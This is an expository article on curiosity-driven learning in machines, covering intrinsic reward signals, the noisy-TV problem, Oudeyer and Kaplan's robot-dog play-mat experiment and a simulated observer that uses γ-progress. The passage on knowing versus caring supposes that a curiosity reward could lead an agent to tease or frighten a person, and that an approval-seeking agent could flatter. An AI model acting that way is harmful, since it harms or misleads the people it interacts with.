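# Curiosity about other people: can a drive to learn make humans and machines take an interest in others?

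## How a machine can be curious, and what an interest in people would add

Curiosity is the drive to find things out for their own sake. Psychologists class it as a form of intrinsic motivation. *Intrinsic motivation, curiosity, and learning* (Oudeyer, Gottlieb and Lopes, 2016) follows the psychologists Richard Ryan and Edward Deci in describing this as doing something for the satisfaction of doing it rather than for a separate result. The usual example is infants who grasp, bite and throw every new object they meet. Since about 1990, computer scientists have built a counterpart of this drive into machines by writing programs that generate their own reward when they meet or learn something new. Much of what humans find out concerns other humans. Researchers in robotics, developmental psychology and AI share the question of whether a machine with a general drive to learn would also come to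 study people, or would need some special push towards them.

### Reward and prediction

Most curious machines use reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. At each step the learner (researchers usually say "agent") receives an observation, takes an action and then receives a number, the reward. Learning gradually changes the agent's policy, which is its rule for choosing actions, so that the total reward it can expect goes up. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the agent maximises the expected value of

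r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The method works the same way wherever the reward comes from. Extrinsic rewards come from outside the agent, such as a game's score or a reward an engineer gives for finishing a task, while intrinsic rewards are computed by the agent's own program from what the agent has seen and learned. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, write the usual combination of the two as r = rᵉ + βrⁱ, where β sets the weight of the intrinsic reward relative to the extrinsic one.

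An intrinsic reward of this sort generally needs a second component, a world model, which predicts the next observation from the current one and the agent's latest action. The prediction error is the difference between the predicted observation and the actual one. The world model is trained to reduce this error, but the error can also contribute to the reward. It then influences where the agent goes next, and therefore what data the model trains on.

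One practical reason to add such a reward is that many tasks give extrinsic reward too rarely for trial and error to get started. Oudeyer (2018), in *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, describes a humanoid robot whose task is to move a ball beyond its reach. It can do this only by pushing a joystick that steers a toy crane into the ball. Random arm movements hardly ever achieve this, so a robot rewarded only for moving the ball has almost nothing to learn from. The version that succeeded set itself many goals and practised the ones at which it was improving. It started with its own hand, hit the joystick by accident, then moved on to the crane, and could move the ball within a few hours. The other agent in the experiment, a second robot that moved around outside the learner's control, was a distraction.

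### From error to progress

The first designs, which Jürgen Schmidhuber developed at the Technical University of Munich around 1990, used prediction error as the reward. This gives a machine something like boredom as well as curiosity. The agent gets a reward when its world model predicts wrongly, so it learns to cause these errors. As the model trains on them and improves, the reward shrinks, and the agent moves on to something it still predicts badly.

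Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, pointed out that in a partly random environment some errors can't be reduced by learning, so an agent rewarded for error goes on collecting reward for them however long its model trains. His remedy was to reward improvement. Another network, the confidence module, learned to estimate how reliable the world model's predictions were in each situation, and the agent's reward was the change in that estimate after each new observation. He tested this in an artificial world of 100 states, whose reactions were partly lawful and partly random. Error on the lawful reactions fell up to ten times faster than under random exploration, because the curious agent soon concentrated on the states where its model could still improve. But random exploration is a weak baseline, and the experiment did not compare rewarding improvement with rewarding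 raw error, so it supports curiosity in general better than it supports this particular form of it.

Schmidhuber kept changing the measure. A 1995 version rewarded the distance between the agent's probabilities before and after an observation. In a 1997 version two programs bet against each other on the outcomes of experiments, with the stake as reward, so that each gained by finding regularities the other had missed. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, brings all of this under one principle. Any regularity in a body of data allows a shorter description of it, as the law of gravity does for a long record of falling apples. Let h stand for everything the agent has observed and done, and C(p, h) for the number of bits that its compression program p needs to encode h. When learning replaces the old program with a new one, the curiosity reward is

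r = C(p_old, h) − C(p_new, h),

the number of bits saved. Both programs have to encode the same history, or the difference would mean nothing.

Data can therefore be dull in two ways. An agent in a dark room can already compress its input almost completely, while an agent in front of a screen of white noise will never be able to compress its input at all. Neither can improve, so neither gets any reward. The agent is rewarded for data between these extremes, and which data those are depends on the observer. A listener's next song, for example, should contain a pattern that the listener has not yet learned but can pick up quickly. Schmidhuber extends the account to science, art, jokes and his own grin while learning to juggle. These are illustrations, and he says that psychologists would still have to check whether people find an activity most rewarding when their predictions of it are improving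 fastest.

Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan, who worked in robotics, arrived at a similar idea and called it learning progress. Progress is hard to measure in robots because they switch between very different activities within seconds. *How can we define intrinsic motivation?* describes an imaginary robot that tries and fails to predict how a leaf will move in the wind, then stares at a white wall, whose colour it predicts perfectly. Comparing its recent error with its earlier error would show a huge improvement, although the robot has learned nothing. Progress only makes sense within one kind of situation, so the algorithm that Oudeyer and Kaplan built with Verena Hafner for real robots sorts experience into regions and tracks the error in each region separately.

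### What counts as intrinsic

The same two researchers also produced the field's standard classification of machine motivations, first in *What is intrinsic motivation?* (Oudeyer and Kaplan, 2007) and then in a revised version with a sharper definition. They sort these motivations into three families. Knowledge-based rewards compare what the agent expected with what happened. They also place empowerment here, a measure of how much an agent's actions can affect what it will later observe. Competence-based rewards depend on how well the agent reaches goals it has set itself, for instance on how fast it is improving at one of them. Morphological rewards don't depend on learning, only on structure in what the agent senses at a given moment, such as sights and sounds that vary together. A talking face would score well on this last measure because its lips move in time with its voice, but a hammer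 would too, because each blow coincides with a sound.

Following the psychologist Daniel Berlyne, Oudeyer and Kaplan count a motivation as intrinsic only if it depends on comparing pieces of information to judge how new, surprising or complex something is, regardless of what the information is about. A search for surprising situations qualifies, but a search for food does not, because the meaning of the stimulus matters. An internal motive can still be extrinsic, as when a child does homework to get a dream job later. A robot may have a sensor channel that indicates the presence of a face or the identity of a speaker, but under this definition a strictly intrinsic reward must use that channel like any other stream of numbers.

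So a reward for learning about people in particular falls outside the strict definition. Machine-learning researchers tend to use the word more loosely, for any reward that the agent generates for itself, which can include this one. Under either definition, it helps to call a reward or an attention bias that singles out people or other agents a "social drive", to distinguish it from general curiosity.

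### Five signals

Five general curiosity signals recur in the literature. In the formulas below, o is the observation that follows and ô is its forecast. P(e) is the probability the agent assigns to an event e based on past experience. H is the entropy of the agent's probabilities, H = −Σ P ln P, which is largest when all outcomes seem equally likely. E is the average prediction error on one kind of situation. Four of the formulas follow Oudeyer and Kaplan, without their constant factors. The fifth signal, disagreement, comes from *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (2019), in which a group of world models trains on the same experience and each makes its own forecast.

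| Signal | Reward | Intuition |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | r = ‖ô − o‖ | The worse the forecast, the larger the reward. |
| Novelty | r = 1 − P(e) | Rare events earn more than common ones. |
| Disagreement | r = variance of ô₁, ô₂, …, ôₖ | Models that have seen too little of something make different guesses about it. |
| Information gain | r = H(before) − H(after) | An event earns reward to the extent that it leaves the agent less uncertain. |
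| Learning progress | r = E(earlier) − E(now) | Reward comes from getting better at predicting one kind of thing, however good or bad the predictions still are. |

A second common form of information gain, used in Schmidhuber's 1995 system, measures how far an observation moves the agent's beliefs. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agent's probabilities after the observation and those before it. Hou and colleagues prove that, under some simplifying assumptions about noise, their version of learning progress is zero exactly when this quantity is zero. In that sense, learning progress can stand in for information gain. It takes little computation, while information gain takes a lot for anything as rich as a camera image.

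### A ball, random motion and peekaboo

Suppose a learner can watch a still ball, a shape that jumps about at random, or a partner who plays peekaboo, hiding and reappearing in a rhythm the learner can pick up. The learner's prediction errors over a fixed period are as follows.

| Activity | Error at start | Error at end | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static ball | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
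| Random motion | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Peekaboo | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

A learner that maximises prediction error watches the random motion. Peekaboo is almost as rewarding at first, at 0.80 against 0.90, but it becomes less rewarding with every round the learner watches, while the reward from the random motion stays at 0.90. A learner that maximises learning progress watches peekaboo, the only activity in which it can make progress. The crude calculation that Oudeyer and Kaplan warned against would fail here too. If a learner using it turned from the random motion to the ball, its error would drop by 0.88, almost three times the real progress available from the game, and it would be rewarded by that amount without having learned anything.

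Once the learner has mastered the game and its error has settled at, say, 0.05, its progress on peekaboo is zero, the same as for the ball and the random motion. It then has no reason to prefer the partner to either, and if a box with buttons is within reach, it will go to the box. The partner can regain its interest by changing the rhythm. The error will then jump, which counts as negative progress and brings a small penalty, and reward will return only as the learner catches up. The learner would also leave if its error stuck at 0.50 because the partner reappeared at unpredictable moments. More than half of the original error would remain, but progress would still be zero, so a measure of progress cannot distinguish a person the learner has fully understood from one it has given up on.

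The learner that stays with the random motion shows noise fixation, in which a curious learner keeps watching something random that it can never learn to predict. This is also called the noisy-TV problem, after an agent that stays in front of a television showing static. It happens because prediction error combines two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the learner's ignorance and can be removed with more data, while aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the world and cannot. According to *Curiosity-Critic* (2026), an agent that maximises prediction error in an environment with this kind of randomness explores no better than one that acts at random.

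An event does not have to be truly random to be unpredictable to a robot. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, describe a robot that might take to running into a wall at full speed because it cannot predict how it will bounce. The bounce obeys ordinary mechanics, but it is noise to the robot because it depends on properties of the wall and of the robot's body that the robot cannot sense.

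Reward for error can nevertheless work well. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, ran agents with no other reward in 54 standard test environments, many of them video games, and found that in many of the games, pursuing curiosity also tended to raise the official score. The agents ran into trouble when randomness was added. An earlier method, in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017), had tried to keep noise out by having the model predict only those changes that the agent could cause or that could affect it, which excludes such things as leaves moving in the wind. But *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes how this filter failed when the agent had a remote control that brought up random pictures on a television. The pictures were a consequence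 of the agent's own actions, so the filter let them through. Something similar should happen with other people. Their behaviour has high contingency, meaning that it depends on what the learner does, so a filter of this kind would let all of it in, including the unpredictable part.

Hou and colleagues compared learning progress with other signals on a simulated car in a valley, measuring how much of the space of positions and speeds each agent explored. One variant of the task added an action that froze the car and replaced the agent's observation with random numbers. In that variant, coverage fell from 91 to 13 per cent for the 2017 filter, from 91 to 61 per cent for disagreement, and from 77 to 67 per cent for learning progress. Learning progress thus gave the highest coverage with noise, but its lead over disagreement is uncertain because the results varied widely across five runs, and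 it did clearly worse without noise. Progress is also hard to measure because it is the difference between two uncertain numbers. In WorldLLM, a system in which a language model forms and revises theories about its surroundings, plain prediction error beat a progress signal because the progress was hard to estimate. Researchers are still working on better estimates. A 2020 refinement was made for a simulated observer of moving agents, and *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026) looks for progress in the changes that learning makes to the model's own parameters.

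*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026), a position paper co-written by Schmidhuber, argues that today's language-model agents mostly are not curious. To count as curious, an agent must predict how its environment will respond to its actions, improve those predictions from the responses it gets, choose actions because it expects to learn from them, and keep the improvement after the text of the conversation is gone. Amayuelas and colleagues largely accept that a language model improves its predictions during a conversation, even with fixed weights, but they argue that it does not choose its next question in order to learn and that it loses what it has learned when the context ends. By this standard, an assistant that asks its user a wide variety of questions shows no curiosity about the user unless it picks a question because the answer is likely to improve its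 picture of that person.

### Three hypotheses about people

People ought to interest a learner that is drawn to whatever it is making progress on. They are less predictable than a ball and more predictable than static, they respond to what the learner does, and there is always more to learn about them. The simplest hypothesis is therefore that general curiosity is enough to lead a learner to people. Oudeyer lends this some support, noting that robots can come to tell themselves, objects and other agents apart simply by how learnable each one is. If the hypothesis is right, a learner with no information about which inputs come from people should still end up spending its time on them. Its interest should fade as its progress slows, and a sufficiently intricate machine should hold its attention just as well as a person would.

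There is good reason to doubt this, because what people do depends on what they believe, want and remember, and a learner can't observe any of that directly. Like the robot at the wall, a simple learner might face real causes that it can't see, and a reward for progress would then lead it away from people and towards toys. The learner also has to spend some time on an activity before any progress shows, and if other things in the room are quicker to learn, it may never spend enough time on people. The second hypothesis is therefore that curiosity needs a built-in bias of attention towards people, such as a tendency to look at faces or listen to voices. The reward can stay entirely general, because the bias only ensures that the learner has enough early experience of people for progress to begin. If this hypothesis is right, a learner without the bias should fail to develop an interest in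 people.

The third hypothesis is that even this is not enough, and that learning about people needs its own reward. A learner could get steadily better at predicting how a person's eyebrows move, or when their hands will open in peekaboo, without ever estimating what that person wants, because prediction error over a camera image is mostly error about pixels. On this view, a designer or evolution has to build in a reward specifically for finding out about a person's goals, beliefs or character. A designer must also decide whether to reward the learner for being right about the person or merely for becoming sure.

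Which of these hypotheses is right may depend on the setting. General curiosity could be enough to interest a robot in people when it is on a play mat with two toys and one talkative companion, but not when it is in a house with a television.

### Knowing people and caring about them

All three hypotheses concern wanting to know about people, which is different from wanting their company, wanting their approval or wanting them to do well. Once it has mastered peekaboo, a learner that wants only to know leaves, while one that wants company stays, because its reward is for the partner's presence and does not run out as the partner becomes familiar. The learner that wants company may even prefer what is familiar. Oudeyer and Kaplan's typology includes a reward that rises as prediction error falls. This is closer to the comfort of an old friend than to curiosity, and it would draw an agent back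 to whatever it already predicts best.

A learner that wants approval repeats whatever made its partner smile. Schmidhuber distinguishes this motive from curiosity when he discusses artists, who may crave an audience's praise or money in addition to the intrinsic reward of making something new. An agent that seeks approval has a use for knowledge of people only as far as it helps win that approval, and flattering people may take less knowledge than understanding them.

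Curiosity about a person also differs from wanting their good. A learner that wanted its partner's good would stop the game when the partner grew tired, even while it was learning fastest. No curiosity signal contains a term for how the other person is doing. Schmidhuber explicitly leaves aside the possibility that curiosity might "kill the cat", meaning harm the curious agent. When the agent is studying a person, its curiosity can also harm that person. If teasing or frightening the partner produces reactions that the learner can gradually learn to predict, every formula that rewards learning will reward teasing and frightening.

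## Robots that came to prefer vocal exchanges

*Discovering communication* (Oudeyer and Kaplan, 2006) describes an early attempt to show that general curiosity can lead a learner to take an interest in others, using two robot dogs on a baby's play mat. The experiment was meant to help explain why children put so much effort into learning to communicate, an old question for which Oudeyer and Kaplan considered three answers.

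Natural selection may have given children a motive specifically for social interaction or communication. Oudeyer and Kaplan object that the evolutionary advantage of language is harder to establish than people often assume, and that such a motive would not explain why children go on to learn such complex skills when simple ones are enough for interacting with people. Another possibility is that children communicate to get other things they need, such as food or comfort, but a child who can already ask for a drink still goes on to learn grammar. Oudeyer and Kaplan favour a third explanation, that children take up communication because it is interesting to learn. On this view, the curiosity that makes children play with objects also leads them to communicate, without a motive specific to people.

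Oudeyer and Kaplan's case against the first two answers is weaker than it looks. A built-in social motive could draw a child to voices, and general curiosity could then keep the child improving. They themselves think that several drives work together in real development. They also concede that their robot does not reproduce the open-ended growth of children's language, which they say the other answers fail to explain. Their experiment tests only whether a learner with no social motive will end up practising an exchange with another agent.

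### Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity

The robot's only motivation was learning progress, which an algorithm called Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity computes. The algorithm's world model uses the current sensor readings and motor settings, all plain numbers, to predict the next sensor readings. It has no predefined categories of situations, so the algorithm forms its own as it runs.

At the start, a single region covers every possible combination of sensor readings and motor settings. The robot stores each combination it has tried, along with the readings that followed. When a region holds more than a set number of these examples, the algorithm splits it in two. *The Playground Experiment* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and colleagues, 2005) used a limit of 50 in an earlier version that had toys but no second robot. Each split is made at one value of a single channel, such as a certain angle of the head. The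 algorithm chooses the split that makes the outcomes within each part as similar as possible, by minimising the sum of their variances, weighted by the number of examples in each part. Regions where the robot spends more time fill up and split sooner, so its categories become finest where it is learning most.

Each region has its own predictor. The robot used a very simple kind, which finds the most similar example in the region and predicts that the same thing will happen again. After each action, the region records the squared error

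e = ‖Ŝ − S‖²,

where Ŝ stands for the predicted sensor readings and S for the actual ones. Single errors jump about too much to reveal a trend, so the algorithm smooths them. With a smoothing parameter of 25 and a time window of 15, the learning progress in a region is

L = ⟨e⟩(15 actions ago) − ⟨e⟩(now),

where ⟨e⟩ is the average of 26 successive errors. The two averages have 11 errors in common, so L in effect compares the latest 15 errors with 15 from further back. This number is the robot's reward. Each region counts only the actions that fall within it, so the robot can leave an activity for an hour and its progress there will still be measured against its last attempts.

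The regions within which a robot measures its learning progress must not be too narrow. Kaplan and Oudeyer's *In search of the neural circuits of intrinsic motivation* describes a hypothetical robot that measures progress separately for every small group of nearly identical actions. It might squash a plastic toy on the ground to hear the noise, learn the sound within a few tries, and stop. It would probably never try squashing the toy on a sofa or against a wall. A broader category such as "squashing toys on surfaces" keeps the activity interesting long enough for the robot to explore it.

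To choose an action, the robot generates a sample of possible motor settings and finds the region that each would fall into. It estimates that the next action in a region will bring as much progress as the last one there did. It then takes the most promising action 65 per cent of the time and a random one 35 per cent of the time. Because the estimate for a region changes only when the robot returns there, without random actions it might never retry an activity that seemed unpromising early on. Oudeyer and Kaplan had the robot consider only the reward for its next action, without planning for later rewards, so that they could interpret its behaviour more easily.

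### Two toys and a partner

The learner was an AIBO, a four-legged robot made by Sony. Its seven motor channels set the pan and tilt of its head, the angle and speed of a hitting movement with its front legs, the depth of a crouch during which it opened and closed its mouth, and the pitch and length of the sounds it made. Three of its five sensory channels detected whether an object was in view, whether something was in its mouth, and whether something was swinging close to its nose. The other two gave the pitch and length of any sound it heard.

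These channels had no labels, so the learner had no information that two of its sensors related to sound, or that its voice was different in kind from its legs. Its visual sensor detected tags that the experimenters had put near the objects, and gave the same reading for a toy as for another robot. Three things on the mat could respond to the learner.

| On the mat | What the learner has to do | What it then senses |
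|---|---|---|
| An elephant's ear | Bite it | Something in its mouth |
| A hanging soft toy | Hit it while looking at it | Something swinging near its nose |
| A second AIBO, the "adult" | Make a sound while looking at it | A copy of the sound at a lower pitch |

The adult followed a fixed program and was too far away for the learner to bite or hit.

Each run lasted about half a day. Oudeyer and Kaplan divide one typical run into four stages. At first the learner moved at random, and most of the time it did not face an object. It then concentrated on one part of its body at a time, which made the consequences easier to predict. It bit in all directions, looked around, barked in all directions, went back to biting and finally hit out in all directions. In this stage it would try to bite the adult or bark at the elephant's ear. In the third stage it matched its actions to the objects, biting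 the ear and hitting the hanging toy, often with success. In the last stage it concentrated on making sounds towards the adult and listening to the adult copy them.

According to Oudeyer and Kaplan, vocal exchange came last because it was a little harder to learn. A bite either works or doesn't, while the pitch and length of a reply can take any value within a range. The robot turned to the adult when the adult became the best available source of learning progress, just as it had turned to the toys.

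### Progress niches and early imitation

Oudeyer and Kaplan use the term "progress niche" for a situation in which a learner can make the most progress at a given point in its development. A niche depends on the learner's surroundings, body, method of prediction, and prior learning. Barking at the adult was not a niche for the robot in its first hour, even though the adult was there and would have answered. A niche also disappears as the learner gets better at predicting it.

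Oudeyer and Kaplan suggest that children discover conversation in this way. Playing with sounds becomes worthwhile once children have less to learn from easier activities, and parents then keep it worthwhile by adjusting to what the child can follow. As evidence, they cite research on the special way adults speak to babies. They compare their idea to the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's zone of proximal development, the range of tasks that a child can't yet do alone but can manage with an adult's help. An adult can arrange such tasks, but whether any of them is a progress niche depends on the child. Kaplan and Oudeyer also describe human culture as a huge reservoir of progress niches. If they are right, people could stay interesting for much longer than toys because people keep coming up with new things to learn.

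The same two researchers applied the idea to imitation. In *The progress drive hypothesis*, Kaplan and Oudeyer (2007) note that psychologists credit early imitation with many functions, from coordinating with others to becoming aware of oneself, but have only partly explained what makes infants imitate. Infants seem to start imitating before they clearly distinguish themselves from other people, and imitation may help them learn the distinction. An explanation therefore cannot assume that the infant already has concepts of self and other. Learning progress meets this condition because a learner can compute it from unlabelled channels. In *Intrinsically motivated machines*, they propose that learning progress also helps explain the order in which early forms of imitation develop.

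The robot experiment shows a learner drawn to being imitated, which supports this proposal only indirectly. The adult did all the imitating. The learner had no reason to match anyone's sounds, and it could make as much progress by learning how the adult responded to sounds it chose itself.

### What the experiment leaves open

Oudeyer and Kaplan ran the experiment several times and report that most runs went from acting on the wrong objects to acting on the right ones and then to vocal exchange. They do not say how many runs there were or how many ended in vocal exchange with the adult, and they were still collecting statistics when they published. The same group later used several thousand recorded actions of the real robot to simulate a version with toys and no adult, and ran the simulation 200 times. The simulated robot had a period of regular successful biting in every run and of successful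 hitting in 78 per cent of runs, but it followed the full expected sequence in only 34 per cent. Without similar figures for the experiment with the adult, it is hard to know how reliably this kind of curiosity leads a robot to vocal exchange.

The set-up also favoured the partner. The learner's sounds could have no effect except a reply from the adult, so two of its five sensory channels carried information only about the adult. Oudeyer and Kaplan accept that this amounts to a dedicated channel for communication, but reply that the learner at first treats its voice like any other motor and has to discover that using it has a different kind of result. This is a fair answer to the charge that they built in the knowledge, but it does not address how they arranged the rewards, which may have mattered more. The sound channels read −1 in silence and between 0 and 1 when the learner hears something,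 while the yes-or-no channels vary only between 0 and 1. Because the algorithm squares the errors and adds them up, a wrong prediction about whether the adult will reply adds between 2 and 8 to the total error, while a wrong prediction about whether a bite will succeed adds 1. Learning to predict the adult could therefore earn more reward than learning to predict the ear simply because of how the channels were scaled.

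The exchange may not count as communication. Oudeyer and Kaplan call it a primitive, non-linguistic form of vocal interaction. They argue that predicting a partner's response has a different learning curve from predicting what an object will do, and that more complex communication shares this feature. But they report no run in which the adult answered at random, or in which some other device gave the same answers. A loudspeaker with a visual tag and the same program would have given the learner the same readings. The experiment supports the view that curiosity leads a learner to whatever responds in a way it can learn, which in this case was another robot.

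The experiment's most serious weakness is that the adult was so easy to predict. It used the same rule to copy every sound made in its direction, and it had no memory, moods or plans. The experiment therefore cannot show whether curiosity would work with people, whose beliefs and wishes are hidden. On Oudeyer and Kaplan's account, the learner should also have lost interest in the adult once it could predict the replies, so vocal exchange may have been the final stage only because the run ended there.

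Oudeyer and Kaplan ask how designing a robot and its environment to make communication rewarding differs from giving the robot an innate motive to communicate. They answer that nothing in the robot's learning or motivation is specific to communication, and that the evolution of a general drive to learn is easier to explain than the evolution of a drive to communicate. This is true of the learner, but somebody still has to notice its sounds and answer them consistently. The experimenters' program did this on the mat, and in a family it is mostly parents who do. An infant may need no social drive if the adults around it have one, but then the origin of the adults' interest also needs explaining. Oudeyer and Kaplan do not claim to have a model of child development. They describe the experiment as a "tool for thought", and it succeeds as one by showing that a preference for a partner can arise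 in a learner that cannot recognise one.

### Later work

Oudeyer and the psychologist Linda Smith returned to the experiment ten years later in *How Evolution May Work Through Curiosity-Driven Developmental Process* (2016). They put more weight on differences between runs, but again gave no counts. Most runs ended with the learner vocalising to its partner, but robots with the same algorithm and initial settings sometimes went through the stages in a different order, or even developed qualitatively different behaviour. Oudeyer and Smith attributed these differences to chance and small physical variations, which can change the course of a learner's development.

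The researchers welcome the variety because children also differ in how they develop. But it is a problem for the idea that curiosity alone is enough to explain how children learn to communicate. Nearly all children do learn, so if curiosity leads some learners to a partner and others elsewhere, something else must make the outcome reliable. Attentive parents could do this, as could an inborn tendency to attend to voices.

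Oudeyer and Smith claim that an infant could, in principle, develop early speech skills without a bias specific to speech. They suggest that curiosity evolved because it was generally useful, and that it produced vocal play as a side effect, which was later used for language. They cite simulations in which rewarding learning for its own sake could work better than evolving adaptations to particular tasks when the environment changed quickly. These simulations help explain why curiosity would evolve, but they don't show whether it was enough to start vocal exchange. Oudeyer and Smith also note that curiosity competes with other motives, and that it may have more influence in humans because adults protect human children for so long.

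A more detailed model concentrated on the voice. Moulin-Frier, Nguyen and Oudeyer (2014), in *Self-organization of early vocal development in infants and machines*, gave a simulated learner a realistic model of the human vocal tract. To make a sound lasting 800 milliseconds, the learner chose two successive settings for each of nine controls, such as jaw height and air pressure. It heard the result as six numbers, which described the strength of the voice and its two main resonances at two points in time. The reward was different as well. The learner set itself a target sound, tried to produce it, and scored its competence as

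c = e^(−d),

where d is the distance between the target and the sound it actually made. It favoured targets on which its competence was rising, so it was looking for progress in control and not in prediction.

Moulin-Frier and colleagues first ran nine simulations of 240,000 sounds each, with no adult sounds. Seven of the nine learners began with a mixture of silence and poorly formed sounds, and six eventually reached a stage in which they produced mainly articulated sounds, roughly comparable to syllables. The researchers drew the boundaries between stages by eye, but the counts show a common tendency with plenty of exceptions.

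The researchers then added two adult speech sounds. The learner could practise its own targets or try to reproduce one of the adult sounds, and it chose according to how much progress each was bringing. For about the first 450 updates of its internal model, imitation brought no progress and the learner mostly practised alone. Once it could control its voice well enough, imitation began to bring progress, and it imitated more and more. When it could reproduce the adult sounds well, its progress from imitation slowed and it went back to practising alone more often. The researchers repeated this with two other pairs of adult sounds. The learners sounded much the same early on, but later each moved towards the sounds it had heard.

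Imitation rose and then fell, as the theory of progress niches predicts. The earlier robot experiment had not shown the fall. The model explains when a learner turns to others, but not how it discovers them, because Moulin-Frier and colleagues built in imitation as a separate option. They also assumed that the learner could match adult sounds directly, although a child's vocal tract differs from an adult's in size and shape. The adult in the model never responds to the learner, so its sounds could just as well come from a recording.

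Moulin-Frier and colleagues derive a prediction that researchers could test on children. If infants start to copy adults only when copying brings progress, then simple sounds such as growls should start to influence very young infants earlier than ordinary speech does.

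## A simulated observer that chose to watch lifelike agents

The robot dog had one partner on its play mat, and nothing else there moved at random. Outside a laboratory, a learner has to find other agents among things too simple to hold its interest and things nobody could predict. *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity* (Kim, Sano and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated test of whether curiosity is enough to find them. The researchers, most of them at Stanford University, built an observer that could only look around, surrounded it with moving spheres, and recorded which ones it watched. They gave it no preference for lifelike movement, to see whether one would develop.

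### Spheres in a room

The observer stands at the centre of a virtual room. At each step it turns left or right by 12, 24, 48 or 96 degrees, or stays still. Each quarter of the room contains a few objects, such as a teddy bear or a surfboard, and one or two spheres that carry out a single behaviour. The observer can see at most one of the four behaviours at a time. The spheres have no faces or limbs, and only their movements could make one more interesting than another.

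| Behaviour | What the spheres do |
|---|---|
| Static | Stays in one place |
| Periodic | Moves back and forth between two points |
| Random | Keeps setting off in a new random direction |
| Reaching | Visits the objects in its quarter one after another, while the objects change places from time to time |
| Chasing | One sphere pursues another, which escapes when it gets too close to the edge |
| Peekaboo | Hides when the observer looks at it, peeks out if the observer keeps looking, and comes back into the open when the observer turns away |
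| Mimicry | One sphere moves at random and a second copies its path after a delay |

Kim and colleagues class the last four as lifelike, or "animate". Each has a version that follows fixed rules and a version with some randomness. In the random version of reaching, for example, the sphere picks its next object at random but then heads towards it predictably. The researchers tested the resulting eight behaviours in separate experiments. Only peekaboo depends on what the observer does.

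There were two kinds of room. The mixed room had one static, one periodic, one random and one lifelike behaviour. The noisy room had three random spheres and one lifelike behaviour, which gave an observer prone to fixating on noise plenty of opportunity to do so. In both rooms, the observer's world model had to predict where the spheres would go and whether they would be in view.

### The γ-progress reward

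The observer's reward is a form of learning progress called γ-progress. Kim and colleagues derive it from an ideal reward that the observer cannot compute. The observer's purpose is to end up with a world model that predicts well in some set of test situations. Let θ stand for the model's parameters before it learns from a new observation, θ′ for its parameters afterwards, and L_test for its average loss, or error, on the test situations. The ideal reward is

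r = L_test(θ) − L_test(θ′),

which is how much the new observation improved the model. If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, the rewards from a whole run add up to the first loss minus the last, because every loss in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Maximising the total therefore means finishing with the most accurate model.

An observer exploring an unknown room does not know the test situations in advance, and checking all of them after every step would take too long anyway. Kim and colleagues therefore make some substitutions. They use the observer's own experience in place of the test situations, and then only its latest experience, x. They also assume that recent improvement is a good guide to the improvement that will come next. This leaves a comparison between the current model and an older version of it:

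r = L(θ_old, x) − L(θ_new, x).

The reward is positive when the current model predicts x better than the old one. As with other measures of learning progress, random motion and static spheres bring little reward. Both models predict the same observation, so the observer is not rewarded just for turning from something unpredictable to something easy to predict. It therefore does not need regions like those in the robot dog's algorithm.

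The designer still has to choose the old model. An earlier method, δ-progress, uses the model as it was δ updates ago. A saved copy has to wait δ updates before it is needed, so the computer must hold δ copies at once, and Kim and colleagues found that more than three were impractical with deep neural networks. They used δ = 1 in their comparison. γ-progress keeps only one old model and moves it a little towards the current one after every update:

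θ_old ← γθ_old + (1 − γ)θ_new.

Kim and colleagues set γ to 0.9995, so each update moves the old model 0.05 per cent of the way. After many updates, the old model is a weighted average of all the earlier ones,

θ_old = (1 − γ)(θₖ₋₁ + γθₖ₋₂ + γ²θₖ₋₃ + …),

where θₖ is the current model. The average age of the models in this mixture is 1/(1 − γ), or 2,000 updates. The world model makes ten updates for every 40 steps the observer takes, so the comparison reaches back about 8,000 steps. δ-progress would need 2,000 stored copies to look back equally far, whereas γ-progress needs one extra copy whatever the value of γ.

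Looking further back also gives a larger signal. Suppose the observer's error on a chase falls by 0.0001 with each update. With δ = 1 the reward is 0.0001, which is easily lost among chance variations. If the averaged model performs about as well as a model of its average age, γ-progress gives a reward of about 0.2. But a very long gap makes the observer overestimate how much it still has to learn. Kim and colleagues report similar results for γ from 0.9995 to 0.9999. In a companion paper, *Towards Modeling the Developmental Variability of Human Attention* (Kim, Sano and colleagues, 2020), they report that the observer became indifferent to all the spheres when γ was too small. So general curiosity led to an interest in lifelike agents only if the observer judged its progress over a long enough period.

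More recent methods don't need an old model. Hou and colleagues train a second network to estimate how large the previous model's error would have been, and reward the difference between that estimate and the current error. In *Curiosity-Critic*, the second network instead estimates the error that will remain once the world model has learned all it can, and the reward is the current error minus this estimate. The second network's task is easier than the world model's, because it only has to learn how hard something is to predict, so it can start steering the agent away from noise before the world model predicts well. *Curiosity-Critic* did better than rewards for prediction error or novelty in a small grid world, which contained no other agents.

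### Results in the two rooms

Kim and colleagues compared γ-progress with four other curiosity rewards and with an observer that turned at random. They used three world models to compute the disagreement reward. Their novelty reward was random network distillation, in which one network learns to reproduce the output of another that has fixed, random parameters. The first network does this badly for unfamiliar scenes, so its error can be used to measure novelty.

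They defined final performance as the inverse of the world model's error on test scenes at the end of training. The tests were meant to show whether the model had learned the rule behind a behaviour. For example, the reaching test put the objects in new places, so a model that had only memorised the sphere's old route would fail. They left out the results for the random sphere because there was almost nothing to learn about it. The table gives final performance relative to random looking, which scores 1. It also gives the number of lifelike behaviours, out of eight, in which each type of failure occurred.

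| Reward | Mixed room | Noisy room | Noise fixation | Indifference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ-progress | 7.83 | 13.79 | 0 | 0 |
| δ-progress | 2.20 | 2.46 | 0 | 7 |
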